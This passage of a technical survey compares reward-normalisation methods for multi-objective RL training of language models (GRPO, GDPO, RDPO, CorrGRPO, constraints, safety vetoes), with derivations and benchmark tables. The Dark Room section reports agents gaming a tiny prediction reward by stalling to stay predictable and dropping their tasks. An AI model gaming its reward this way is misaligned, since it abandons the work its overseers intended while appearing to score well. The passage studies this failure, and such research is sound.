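(1 + 5)² / (2·(1² + 5²)) = 0.69

while GDPO scores 1. The second is lower when the rewards are correlated. RDPO does better than GDPO on the combined measure throughout training, but the measure takes equal influence as the ideal. It can't show whether equal influence is what the designer wants.

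The benchmark results are more useful, partly because they include a comparison of GRPO and GDPO by a different group of researchers. These are scores for a smaller Meituan model:

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 72.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 | 83.6 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 59.6 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 60.4 |
| Difficult prompts (Arena-Hard) | 12.9 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
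| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 30.1 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 21.5 |
| Code (FullStackBench) | 55.6 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 56.9 |
| Code (HumanEval+) | 82.9 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 85.4 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 78.5 |

GDPO beat GRPO on three benchmarks, lost on three and tied on one. RDPO was best on every benchmark except creative writing, where all three methods made the model worse, RDPO the most.

For the much larger LongCat-Flash model, Bai and colleagues compared RDPO only with GRPO. On Arena-Hard, RDPO scored 89.0% against GRPO's 82.5% for creative writing, and 76.1% against 65.8% for difficult prompts. The creative writing result was the reverse of that for the smaller model. The mathematics and code results were mixed. Without a GDPO version of the large model, it's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from separate normalisation alone.

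*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) gives more reason to doubt whitening. It tests a similar method against GDPO. Whitening sometimes raised the rewards during training, but accuracy on new problems was slightly lower with three rewards and 0.03 lower with four. The four-reward result comes from only two training runs.

The paper also proves that whitening can reverse a reward if the designer gives the terms different weights. Suppose two rewards have a correlation of ρ, and the lighter weight is a fraction q of the heavier one. Working through the formula, the lighter reward ends up with a negative weight whenever

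ρ > 2q / (1 + q²)

With weights of 1 and 0.5, any correlation above 0.8 causes the method to train the model to score lower on the reward with the smaller weight, even though the designer wanted the model to earn it. In one mathematics experiment with two nearly identical rewards, training did lower the one with the smaller weight. RDPO avoids this problem with two rewards because it weights them equally.

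### Assigning rewards to tokens

Separate normalisation still produces one advantage for the whole answer. If a tool call is correct but has one misplaced bracket, every token receives the same mixture of credit and blame. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps GDPO's separate advantages but distributes each one unevenly across the answer's tokens.

Their method, MRTPO, runs the model over its own answer twice for each reward, once with the information that the reward function checks and once without it. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two runs receive more of that reward's advantage. Zhai and colleagues report that on database queries, tool calls and instructions with several constraints, MRTPO trained models faster and gave better results than the methods they compared it with.

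### Support in training libraries

Liu and colleagues provide implementations of GDPO for three training libraries, TRL, verl and NeMo-RL. In TRL, the setting multi_objective_aggregation controls the order of normalising and summing. The option "normalize_then_sum" normalises each reward within its group, applies the weights, adds the results and then normalises across the batch, as GDPO does.

TRL's default is still "sum_then_normalize", at least in Hugging Face's documentation from around version 1.6.0. A designer who supplies several reward functions and changes nothing else will therefore get ordinary GRPO, with a weight of 1 on every raw score. But TRL records each reward's mean and standard deviation during training, so the designer can check whether one reward has a much larger spread than the rest.

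## When normalisation cancels the weights or amplifies noise

Dividing a reward by its own spread cancels the designer's weight if the program applies that weight before the division. It also turns a meaningless difference into a full-sized training signal when the answers in a group barely differ.

### Weights before and after the division

Suppose a reward r has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ within a group, and the designer multiplies it by a positive weight w. The mean becomes w·μ and the standard deviation becomes w·σ, so the normalised score is

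(w·r − w·μ) / (w·σ) = (r − μ) / σ

A weight of 100 and a weight of 0.01 give the same result. To have any effect, the weight has to multiply the score after the division:

w·(r − μ) / σ

The equations in *Decomposer* (2026) show that GDPO applies its weights after normalising each reward separately. But a designer can still lose the effect of a weight by writing it into the reward function. If a format function returns 0.1 instead of 1 for a correct format, separate normalisation removes the factor of ten.

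A weight applied after dividing by the spread no longer sets a fixed exchange rate, as with the courier robot's separately normalised advantages. With a weight of 0.5, one raw point is worth 2 if the spread is 0.25 and 50 if it is 0.01, and the spread changes from prompt to prompt.

### Equal influence for unequal goals

Giving every reward the same spread is itself a judgement about what matters. Suppose a model writes four programs, and one reward is for correctness and the other for tidy code:

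| Program | Correctness | Tidiness | Plain sum | Sum after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.36 |
| B | 1 | 0.51 | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| C | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.87 |
| D | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Program D scores higher than program A because its code is 0.02 points tidier, even though only A works. The designer can fix this by giving tidiness a weight of 0.1 after the division, which raises A to 0.74 and lowers D to −0.74.

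That weight limits how much tidiness can matter, but it applies equally to real and trivial differences in tidiness. If the tidiness scores were a hundred times closer together, the results would be the same.

### One failure in sixteen

A reward that the model has nearly mastered can produce very large scores. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) gives a formula for a group with m successes, each scoring 1, and k failures, each scoring 0. The normalised score of a failure is

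−√( m·(m + k − 1) / (k·(m + k)) )

Suppose 15 of 16 answers have the correct format. The one failure then scores −3.75, and each success scores 0.25. If half the answers are correct, correctness contributes only 0.97 or −0.97:

| Answer | Plain sum | Sum after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 2 | 1.22 |
| Wrong, right format | 1 | −0.72 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | −2.78 |

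The plain sum gives the last two answers the same reward. After separate normalisation, training most strongly discourages a correct answer with a formatting error, such as a missing tag. The designer may want this, since a program that reads the answers might reject one without the tag. It is harder to justify if the format checker flagged a correctly formatted answer by mistake.

The distortion is fairly mild, though. Dividing by the spread multiplies format differences by 4 and correctness differences by 1.9, so a format failure counts about as much as two wrong answers. For a pass-or-fail reward in a group of 16, the multiplier can't exceed 4, because the spread is at least 0.25 unless all 16 rewards are equal.

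Finer scores have no such protection. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to recommend items and compares their lists with the choices of real people. One version of the reward is the share of people who named an item. Suppose 40 people responded, and only one of eight lists contains an item that anyone named. That list's reward is 1/40 if one person named the item and 1 if all 40 did. Its normalised score is 2.47 in both cases, so an item named by one person counts as much as an item named by everyone.

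With this reward, one training run diverged after about 850 steps. The paper calls the fortyfold amplification a worst case, because the same reward trained another model successfully after the researchers added a length control. They still chose a reward of 0 or 1, whose spread in groups of eight varies by a factor of at most 1.51.

### Amplification in ordinary GRPO

GRPO divides the total by its spread, so it amplifies small differences whenever the totals are close, even if the separate rewards vary a lot. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for detail, and 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.21 for brevity. The first three totals are 1 and the last is 1.01. GRPO gives the last answer an advantage of 1.5, the largest possible in a group of four.

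*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason to use GDPO. The two rewards in the example still nearly cancel after separate normalisation, leaving every sum within 0.02 of zero. GDPO's last step divides by the spread of the sums across the whole batch, so it doesn't magnify these small sums as long as other prompts have sums of ordinary size.

A more common case is a group in which every answer fails the main task, so only a minor reward varies between them. Suppose four failed attempts earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on that reward. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16 whether the reward's weight is 0.1, 0.01 or any other positive number. The weight cancels, as it does in separate normalisation.

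### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how this can affect a real training run. The main experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task, and earns 10 points for success and nothing for failure. GRPO compares four attempts at each task.

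Success is rare at first, so Wang added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. At each step, the agent predicts things such as its location and whether it will see any objects. A program scores the prediction from 0 to 1, and the reward is

λ·(current score − previous score)

with λ = 0.1. Over an episode, the intermediate scores cancel and leave only λ times the last score minus the first. The prediction reward can therefore change an episode's total by at most 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for success.

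Nevertheless, the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate fell to about 1%, compared with 49.5% without the prediction reward. Its predictions became perfect, and it used all 50 steps without completing the task. It had learned to stay in situations where it could predict everything. Wang named the paper after an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprises doesn't sit in a dark room.

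The collapse reinforces itself. When all four attempts in a group fail, the agent is rewarded mainly for being predictable. Predictable behaviour leads to fewer successes, so more groups fail completely. In one run, the share of groups with no successes rose to 100% and stayed there.

### Three weights, one result

Wang's algebra shows why a smaller weight doesn't help. In a group of failures, an attempt's total is

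R = C + λ·s − p

where C is the shared task reward, s is the accumulated prediction score and p is a penalty for invalid actions. If s accounts for most of the variation, the advantage is approximately

(s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

which doesn't contain λ. If the penalty accounts for most of the variation, λ drops out as well, but then the prediction reward has little influence. The weight matters only when the two contributions are of similar size.

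Wang tested weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about ±7 at 0.01 and 0.1, and about ±9 at 0.03. All three runs collapsed, with final success rates of 0% or 1%.

Advantages can get this large because the program treats every step as a separate sample and normalises all the steps of the four attempts together. A group can contain up to 200 numbers, so an advantage can reach about 14. In a group of four numbers, the limit would be 1.5.

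### What prevented the collapse

Wang then changed one part of the set-up at a time. The table gives the average success rate over the last six checks during training, and the result of a final test on 140 tasks:

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Last six checks | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
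| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Same, with groups of only failures left out | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Same, with each reward normalised separately | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Removing the division restored the success rate to the baseline or slightly above it. The last row shows that the agent did at least as well without the prediction reward, so that reward still contributed nothing useful.

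Normalising each reward separately, in the style of GDPO, prevented the collapse, but the agent still did worse than the baseline. A second run scored 32.1% on the final test, against 40.7% for its own baseline. The margins of error overlap, so the result is only suggestive. Wang describes the method as a capped version of the same amplifier.

Wang switched off the division 70 steps after one agent had collapsed, but the agent never recovered. Gradually lowering the weight to zero worked only if the weight reached zero before performance began to fall.

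Amplification alone wasn't enough to cause a collapse. The baseline agents had the same penalty for invalid actions and divided rewards the same way, but they didn't collapse. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, success fell to 23.4%, but the agent didn't get stuck. The worst outcome seems to require a reward that keeps varying and that the agent can exploit.

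### How far the Dark Room result reaches

Wang is an independent researcher and the paper's only author. Most of the runs that investigate the cause use a single random seed, and each check during training covers only 32 episodes. All the models come from one family, and all the agents use the same software and the same kind of prediction reward. ALFWorld training ran for a quarter of the usual budget.

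Using groups larger than four didn't prevent the collapse. Agents with groups of 4, 8 and 16 reached zero success at steps 85, 135 and 80, respectively. The collapse also happened in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where adding the prediction reward cut the success rate from 60.4% to 1.0%. With the prediction reward but without the division, the success rate was 59.4%.

Wang recorded predictions before the runs finished, including some that turned out to be wrong, which makes selective reporting less likely. One wrong prediction was that the largest model would collapse last, but it collapsed before the middle one. The central claim is also easy to check, since doing so takes one line of algebra and a change to one setting.

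Wang tried training the agent directly on the correct predictions through a separate loss instead of putting them in the reward, so the loss's weight never passes through GRPO's division. The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rose to 68.6% in the final test. However, training on shuffled predictions gave 81.4% and training on random words gave 87.1%, so the content of the predictions wasn't responsible for the gain. With the largest model, success fell to zero in two of three runs on the correct predictions.

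### A bound for prompts with little variation

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give a more general account of why low-spread prompts are risky. Let V be the variance of the reward across answers to one prompt, and let s be the gradient of an answer's log-probability, which is the direction that makes the answer more likely. If advantages are rewards minus their mean, the average gradient g satisfies

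‖g‖ ≤ √V · √(average of ‖s‖²)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the upper limit on a prompt's gradient is proportional to √V, where V is the variance of the rewards for its answers. If the variance falls by a factor of 100, the limit falls by a factor of 10. Prompts whose answers all score about the same therefore have little effect on the model. Dividing the advantages by √V makes the limit the same for every prompt, so it no longer keeps the effect of these prompts small.

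The researchers also compare the gradient with its random error. If a reward consists of an answer's real quality plus noise with a standard deviation of σ, and the group has G answers, they show that

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √G · √V / σ

This bound is weaker than it looks because V includes the variance of the noise, so the right-hand side is at least √G even if the reward is pure noise. The proof still works if V counts only the variation in real quality, which gives a more useful limit. With eight answers, a spread of 0.01 in real quality and a noise spread of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.28.

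Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies signal and noise equally, so this ratio doesn't change. But in this example it multiplies both by about ten, so a prompt that provides almost no information about quality has much more influence on the batch.

The researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the task reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed about the same. Prompts with almost no variance still produced sizeable task gradients, but these carried little useful information. The researchers therefore trained only on the prompts with the highest variance, which improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding.

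The filter measures only the total reward, however, so a minor term can decide which prompts it keeps.

By contrast, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues for dividing by the standard deviation, on the grounds that prompts with low variance are consistent and deserve larger advantages, and that the division steadies training by reducing the variance of the gradient. Which view is right depends on why the variance is low. A precise reward can give small but reliable differences, while a group of failures may differ only by accident.

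### Four failed runs

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports four failed attempts to normalise rewards separately. The model was a search agent with five reward terms: answer quality, support from sources, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. Verma compares the runs with an earlier one that used a single combined reward:

| Run | Design | Where it stopped | Reported result |
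|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | five separately normalised terms | not measured | failed |
| G2 | terms for search strategy | not measured | crashed or unstable |
| G3 | strategy terms with conditions | out of memory at about step 213 | no learning |
| G4 | a budget for each term's extra benefit | about step 250 | no learning |

Verma says that his method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, is not the GDPO of Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA. Like GDPO, his method normalises each reward within the group and then combines the results. But his description doesn't mention GDPO's final division across the batch, and some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without that step.

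Verma overstates the evidence by calling the four runs a clean negative result. Two have no measurements and one ran out of memory. The successful run also used Clip-Cov, a method that keeps the model's choices varied, and the failed runs changed more than the normalisation. The book gives no accuracy figures for the four runs that would allow a direct comparison.

He argues that the terms were correlated, so their gradients partly cancelled. This is plausible in part. Positively correlated rewards reinforce each other, but the rewards for answer quality and low cost may conflict, because an agent that searches more may find better answers and also cost more. Separate normalisation would also have diluted the reward for answer quality. With five uncorrelated, equally weighted terms, that reward would account for only a fifth of the variation in the total.

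The runs did suggest a warning sign. About 15 steps before the reward fell, the number of searches per question jumped. Verma recommends saving the model and intervening when that number exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, but says the threshold is only a rule of thumb.

### Putting a floor under the standard deviation

Most implementations add a small number ε to the standard deviation before dividing by it. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* says that ε stabilises a nearly constant format reward. But if every answer has the correct format, the normalised score is zero for any ε. If one answer in sixteen fails, the standard deviation is 0.25, and adding the 0.000001 used in Wang's software makes no practical difference.

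A floor on the divisor has an effect only when it is larger than the standard deviation. If the program divides by the standard deviation or 0.5, whichever is larger, the one format failure in sixteen scores −1.88 instead of −3.75. When the standard deviation is below the floor, weights work again, because halving a reward halves its normalised score.

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses a lower limit of this kind for agents that operate phone apps, and reports fewer gradient spikes. It also rescales the advantages smoothly as the spread changes, so the improvement may not come from the limit alone.

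The drawback is that a floor is set in the reward's own units, so the designer has to know roughly how large a meaningful difference is. A floor of 0.5 makes sense for a reward between 0 and 1, but it would do nothing for the courier robot's collisions, which are measured in newtons.

Replacing the standard deviation with a more robust measure can make the problem worse. Verma's survey of GRPO variants includes MC-GRPO, which uses the median and the median distance from it to reduce noise in groups of two to four answers. If 15 of 16 answers score 1, the median is 1 and 15 of the distances from it are zero, so the median distance is also zero. Without a floor on the divisor, the program would then divide by zero or by ε.

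### Subtracting only the mean

The simplest alternative is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. This method, which restored Wang's agents, preserves the full effect of the designer's weights and keeps small differences small.

Leaving out the division also brings back the original problem with scale. When Liu and colleagues did this in their tool-calling experiment, the model never learned the correct format, probably because the correctness reward had a much wider range than the format reward. Leaving out the division is safest when the designer has already put the rewards on sensible scales.

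The division also affects how much the model learns from easy and hard prompts. For a reward of 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's update is

σ · Δ

where Δ is the difference between the average gradients of correct and incorrect answers. Without the division, the update is σ²·Δ. For the same Δ, a prompt that the model answers correctly half the time has about twice the effect of one with a single failure in sixteen under GRPO, and about four times the effect without the division. Subtracting only the mean therefore shifts training away from nearly solved prompts.

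*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives another reason to leave out the division. The division hides how far apart two answers are, and in larger groups it can also change what the model learns, even after long training. In a numerical calculation with a bonus for varied answers, it moved the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19. In groups of four and eight, models with 9 billion parameters ended up within 0.01 of the predicted values.

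A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that a group with little variation doesn't get its own small divisor. In Wang's experiments, a method that normalises across the batch avoided the collapse, with 48.4% success against 55.2% for its own baseline, though each figure comes from a single run. The evidence from *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* is mixed, because dividing by each group's own standard deviation improved its 2-billion-parameter model's results.

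### Scoring by rank

A program can also normalise each answer's rank instead of its score, which limits the influence of outliers. If four answers score 0, 1, 2 and 100, their normalised ranks are −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, so the score of 100 has no more effect than a score of 3 would.

But scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 produce the same values. Ranking cancels any positive weight applied beforehand, and it amplifies tiny differences as much as dividing by the standard deviation does.

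Ties also affect the result. If 15 of 16 answers tie for first place, there are only two distinct ranks, and normalising them gives the failure −3.75, as before. The program can reduce this to −1.58 by always dividing by the standard deviation of sixteen untied ranks. RDPO compresses the gaps between scores but keeps some information about their size, so it avoids part of the problem.

### CorrGRPO

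CorrGRPO, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, keeps the designer's weights but changes the divisor. It adds up the weighted rewards and subtracts the mean, as GRPO does, and then divides by

√(sum of all the correlations between the rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1, and counts each pair twice. For two rewards with correlation ρ, the divisor is √(2 + 2ρ). It is 1.41 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are identical, so adding an exact copy of a reward doesn't double the advantage.

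In Hu and colleagues' example, the third reward's own variance makes up 91.1% of the covariance sum, and GRPO divides by 3.94, the square root of that sum. The first two rewards each have a correlation of 0.11 with the third and 0.98 with each other. The entries of the correlation matrix therefore add up to 5.39, and CorrGRPO divides by the square root of that, 2.32. This makes every advantage in the group 1.7 times as large as with GRPO.

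The ranking of the answers and the ratios between their advantages don't change. Hu and colleagues prove that, for any one group, the two methods push the model in the same direction and differ only in how far. The third reward still determines most of the result, so CorrGRPO doesn't help a designer who has the units wrong.

CorrGRPO could help with the dark room problem, though nobody seems to have tested this. It leaves out rewards that don't vary within the group, so if only the prediction reward varies, the divisor is 1 and that reward's weight of 0.1 keeps its full effect. Strong conflicts between rewards are still risky. At a correlation of −0.98, the divisor for two rewards is 0.2, which makes every difference five times larger.

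### CorrGRPO, GRPO and GDPO on code

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on their code-writing task with seven reward terms. The table gives the average share of problems solved at the first attempt on four benchmarks:

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
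| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

Normalising the seven rewards separately made little difference to the average. GDPO is within 0.2 points of GRPO for the three smaller models and 1.6 points ahead for the largest. This is a useful independent test because most of the rewards depend on one another and the designers chose the weights deliberately.

CorrGRPO has the best average at every model size, but it doesn't lead on every measure. With the largest model, it solved 55 problems (24.1%) in the test set that matched the training data, while GRPO solved 36 (15.8%). However, 80.7% of CorrGRPO's programs ran without errors, compared with 85.5% of GRPO's.

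The reason for the improvement isn't clear. The total reward can't exceed 1.5, so its standard deviation is at most about 0.8, while CorrGRPO's divisor is at least 1 unless some rewards conflict. CorrGRPO's advantages were therefore probably smaller throughout. Hu and colleagues find that models trained with CorrGRPO often kept their choices varied for longer, which smaller updates could also explain. Testing a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, with a suitable learning rate, would help show whether the correlations matter.

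The researchers also put CorrGRPO's divisor into GDPO's last step. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 48.9% to 48.2%. Separate normalisation has already given the rewards similar spreads, so the new divisor mostly changes the size of the whole batch's update.

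## Setting priorities by conditions, constraints and adjustable weights

After normalising the rewards, the designer must still choose weights, and some priorities are hard to express as weights. For example, a building manager might accept at most one collision an hour without having decided how much of another reward would justify a collision. Some methods let the designer state a condition, a limit or an order of priority instead. Others adjust the weights during training or leave the choice until after training. Most of these methods still include a number whose effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

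### Lowering the length weight

Liu and colleagues tested whether weights alone could make a model prioritize correctness over brevity. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on their mathematics task, keeping the weight for correctness at 1 and setting the weight for staying within 4,000 tokens to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On AIME, the share of overlong answers changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. That share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

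The researchers' explanation is that the length reward is much easier to earn, so the model learns it first whatever the weights are. The exchange rate may matter as well. On AIME, the untrained model got 55.4% of answers right and kept 14.4% within the limit, compared with 53.1% and 99.8% after training with GDPO and equal weights. If the length weight is w, the average scores before and after are

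0.554 + 0.144·w and 0.531 + 0.998·w

which are equal at w = 0.027. Even the lowest weight in the experiment was about nine times too high to make the original long answers worthwhile. This is only a rough guide, because the model didn't train on AIME and GDPO applies its weights after normalisation. But it shows why a weight of 0.5 need not put correctness first, even though it makes length sound half as important.

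GDPO's normalisation also keeps the penalty for overlong answers large. If one answer in a group of sixteen is overlong, it gets a normalised score of −3.75, the same as a single format failure. A weight of 0.5 reduces this to −1.88, still nearly twice the penalty for a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct. At a weight of 0.25, the two penalties are about equal.

### Rewarding length only in correct answers

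The alternative is a conditioned reward. The designer decides which term is more important and sets a threshold for it, and the program adds the less important term only when the more important one reaches that threshold. In this case, a short answer gets the length reward only if it is also correct.

With the condition, the model no longer rushed to shorten its answers at the start of training, and its correctness fell only slightly before recovering. The table gives accuracy for both versions of the length reward, with the share of overlong answers in brackets:

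| Problems | GRPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, plain | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| AMC | 83.8% (0.6%) | 82.9% (8.6%) | 84.0% (0.3%) | 85.9% (3.8%) |
| MATH | 94.1% (0.5%) | 93.2% (2.7%) | 93.9% (0.1%) | 93.9% (1.4%) |
| Minerva | 53.2% (0.2%) | 53.2% (2.5%) | 53.8% (0.1%) | 53.4% (1.0%) |
| Olympiad | 60.2% (1.1%) | 59.1% (10.3%) | 59.7% (0.4%) | 60.8% (6.2%) |

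With GDPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, enough to beat the untrained model. The other gains were smaller, and accuracy on Minerva fell slightly. With GRPO, the condition allowed many more long answers but improved accuracy only on AIME. Even the largest gain is only one or two of AIME's 30 problems.

Liu and colleagues' claim that a condition forces the model to maximise the more important reward first is too strong. Suppose a model can answer a hard question at length and be right 80% of the time, or briefly and be right 50% of the time. With the condition and both weights at 1, the long answer averages 0.8 points and the short one averages 0.5 × 2 = 1 point, so training still favours the short answer.

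In general, the conditioned reward favours the short answer when

p_short·(1 + w) > p_long

where p_short and p_long are the chances of being right. Here the long answer wins only if the length weight is below 0.6. Without the condition, the weight would have to be below 0.3. So the condition makes correctness harder to trade away, but the size of the weight still matters. This agrees with a second sweep, in which lowering the weight of the conditioned reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

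A condition also prevents the minor reward from dominating when every answer in a group is wrong, because all the answers then get a length reward of zero. If Wang had conditioned the prediction reward on success, it couldn't have dominated the groups of failures in the Dark Room experiments, but it also couldn't have guided an agent that never succeeds, which was its purpose. Likewise, if the important term rarely reaches the threshold, the model learns almost nothing about the other term.

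### A veto for unsafe conversations

Safety is a common reason for wanting a strict priority. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated patient to train a 9-billion-parameter language model to care for people with dementia. After each conversation, another language model scores progress on the care task from 0 to 8, the caregiver's manner from 0 to 8 and the patient's final state from 0 to 4. The training program also rewards each turn that reduces the patient's distress or resistance. A separate check flags serious safety violations, such as agreeing that the patient may take a second dose of medicine.

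The GRPO version in the comparison subtracts 5 points for a violation. If we leave out the rewards for single turns, an unsafe conversation with full marks scores 20 − 5 = 15 and a safe one with scores of 5, 5 and 2 gets 12, so training would favour the unsafe conversation.

Separate normalisation doesn't rule this out. Song and colleagues warn that with GDPO, an unsafe conversation with a task score of 8 could have a higher advantage than a safe one with a score of 5, though they give this as an illustration and don't report observing it. Whether it can happen depends on the standard deviations of the scores. A yes-or-no safety score has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a violation lowers it by at least 2 standard deviations. If the task scores have a standard deviation of 2, the 3-point lead is 1.5 standard deviations, so the unsafe conversation would also need higher scores on other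 rewards.

T²-GRPO uses a veto for unsafe conversations. A safe conversation keeps its ordinary advantage, which is the sum of five rank-based scores, each between −1 and 1, and so lies between −5 and 5. Every turn in an unsafe conversation gets an advantage of −16, so it always ranks below a safe one, however good the care is.

The ablation adds the parts of the method to GDPO:

| Method | Care quality | Conversations with a violation |
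|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| GDPO with ranks and rewards for each turn | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| All three (T²-GRPO) | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto alone cut violations by more than half but slightly lowered the quality of care. When added to the other two changes, it cut violations without lowering quality. A language model judged both measures, and the patients were simulated. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary penalty of a similar size, so the improvement may come from the size of the −16 as much as from the veto.

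That number still determines how much risk of a violation a gain in performance can offset. Suppose a habit raises the agent's average advantage in safe conversations from 1 to 1.5 but causes a violation 2% of the time. Its expected advantage is 0.98 × 1.5 − 0.02 × 16 = 1.15, which is more than 1, so training still encourages it. The veto determines how training ranks individual conversations, but training evaluates a policy by its average over many conversations, so it can still favor a habit with a small enough risk of a violation.

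### Setting a limit

With a constraint, the designer states the limit directly, for example at most one collision an hour, and the training program finds the weight. The usual tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a collision weight λ that changes during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η·(C − d))

Here C is the number of collisions an hour under the current policy, d is the limit and η is a step size. The weight rises when C is above d and falls when C is below it.

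Take the courier robot that can drive at any speed and makes 5 + 2.5·√c deliveries an hour when it has c collisions. Its best policy has c = (1.25/λ)² collisions, up to a maximum of 4. If the limit is 1, the step size is 0.25 and λ starts at zero, the first two updates are

0 + 0.25·(4 − 1) = 0.75

0.75 + 0.25·(2.78 − 1) = 1.19

and the robot's behaviour changes as follows:

| | Collision weight | Collisions an hour | Deliveries an hour |
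|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| After one update | 0.75 | 2.78 | 9.17 |
| After two updates | 1.19 | 1.10 | 7.62 |
| Eventually | 1.25 | 1 | 7.5 |

A designer who tried fixed weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 would find that 2 is the lowest that meets the limit. At that weight the robot makes 6.56 deliveries and has 0.39 collisions an hour, which is fewer collisions than the limit requires and almost one delivery an hour less than it could make. A finer grid would get closer but take more training runs. With ten values for each weight, three limits would take 1,000 runs, whereas the update rule can adjust three multipliers in one run. The update rule works only if λ changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up, as the example assumes.

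The multiplier doesn't settle if the robot has only the fast and careful policies. Starting from λ = 1.2 with a step size of 0.1, the robot drives fast for one period, which raises λ to 1.5, and then carefully for three, which brings it back to 1.2. It drives fast a quarter of the time, so it averages one collision and 6.25 deliveries an hour. But the designer has to save one policy at the end, which will have either four collisions an hour or none.

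The right step size also depends on the scale of the measurement. If the builders switch to the force sensor, the limit becomes 200 newtons an hour. The gap between measurement and limit is then 200 times larger and the right weight is 200 times smaller, so the step size must be 40,000 times smaller. If the designer leaves it at 0.25, the first update raises λ to 150 per newton, equivalent to 30,000 deliveries per collision. The robot stops taking any risk, λ falls back to zero in three more updates, and the cycle starts again. Measuring the violation as a fraction of the limit, C/d − 1, removes the units.

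If no policy can meet the limit, λ rises for as long as training continues, and the penalty eventually outweighs every other reward term. Because the limit applies to an average, the robot can also meet it and still have four collisions in some hours.

Researchers also use constraints with language models. According to Song and colleagues, the 2024 method Safe RLHF treats helpfulness and harmlessness as a constrained optimization problem and trains a separate model to score each.

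### Limiting each term's influence

A designer can also limit how far each reward term may move the policy in one update, as the 2020 algorithm MO-MPO does. The limit is a KL divergence, which has no units, so it does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

To see how this works, suppose the courier robot uses the fast and careful policies equally often. For each reward term, the program calculates a target, the behaviour that the term alone would favour:

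target probability ∝ current probability × exp(return on the term / η)

It chooses η so that the KL divergence between the target and the current policy equals the limit for that term. If both limits are 0.02, the delivery term's target policy drives fast 60% of the time, and the collision term's target policy drives carefully 60% of the time. Measuring collisions in newtons makes the collision term's η 200 times larger and leaves its target unchanged.

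The program then trains the policy to match the targets. The best compromise is their average, which here is the current policy. If the designer lowers the delivery limit to 0.005, the delivery target drops to 55% fast driving and the average to 47.5%, so the robot becomes a little more careful with each update.

The designer sets the relative influence of the terms but gives up control of the exchange rate between them. The delivery target would still be 60% if fast driving brought 0.05 extra deliveries an hour instead of 5, because η would shrink to match. As with separate normalisation, a difference that hardly matters can have as much influence as a large one.

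### Removing conflicts between updates

GCR-PPO, the algorithm in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, requires only that the designer sort the reward terms into two classes. Task terms describe what the robot should achieve, and regularisers, such as penalties for high torque, describe how it should move. If a regulariser's gradient g points partly against a task gradient h, so that g·h is negative, the program replaces it with

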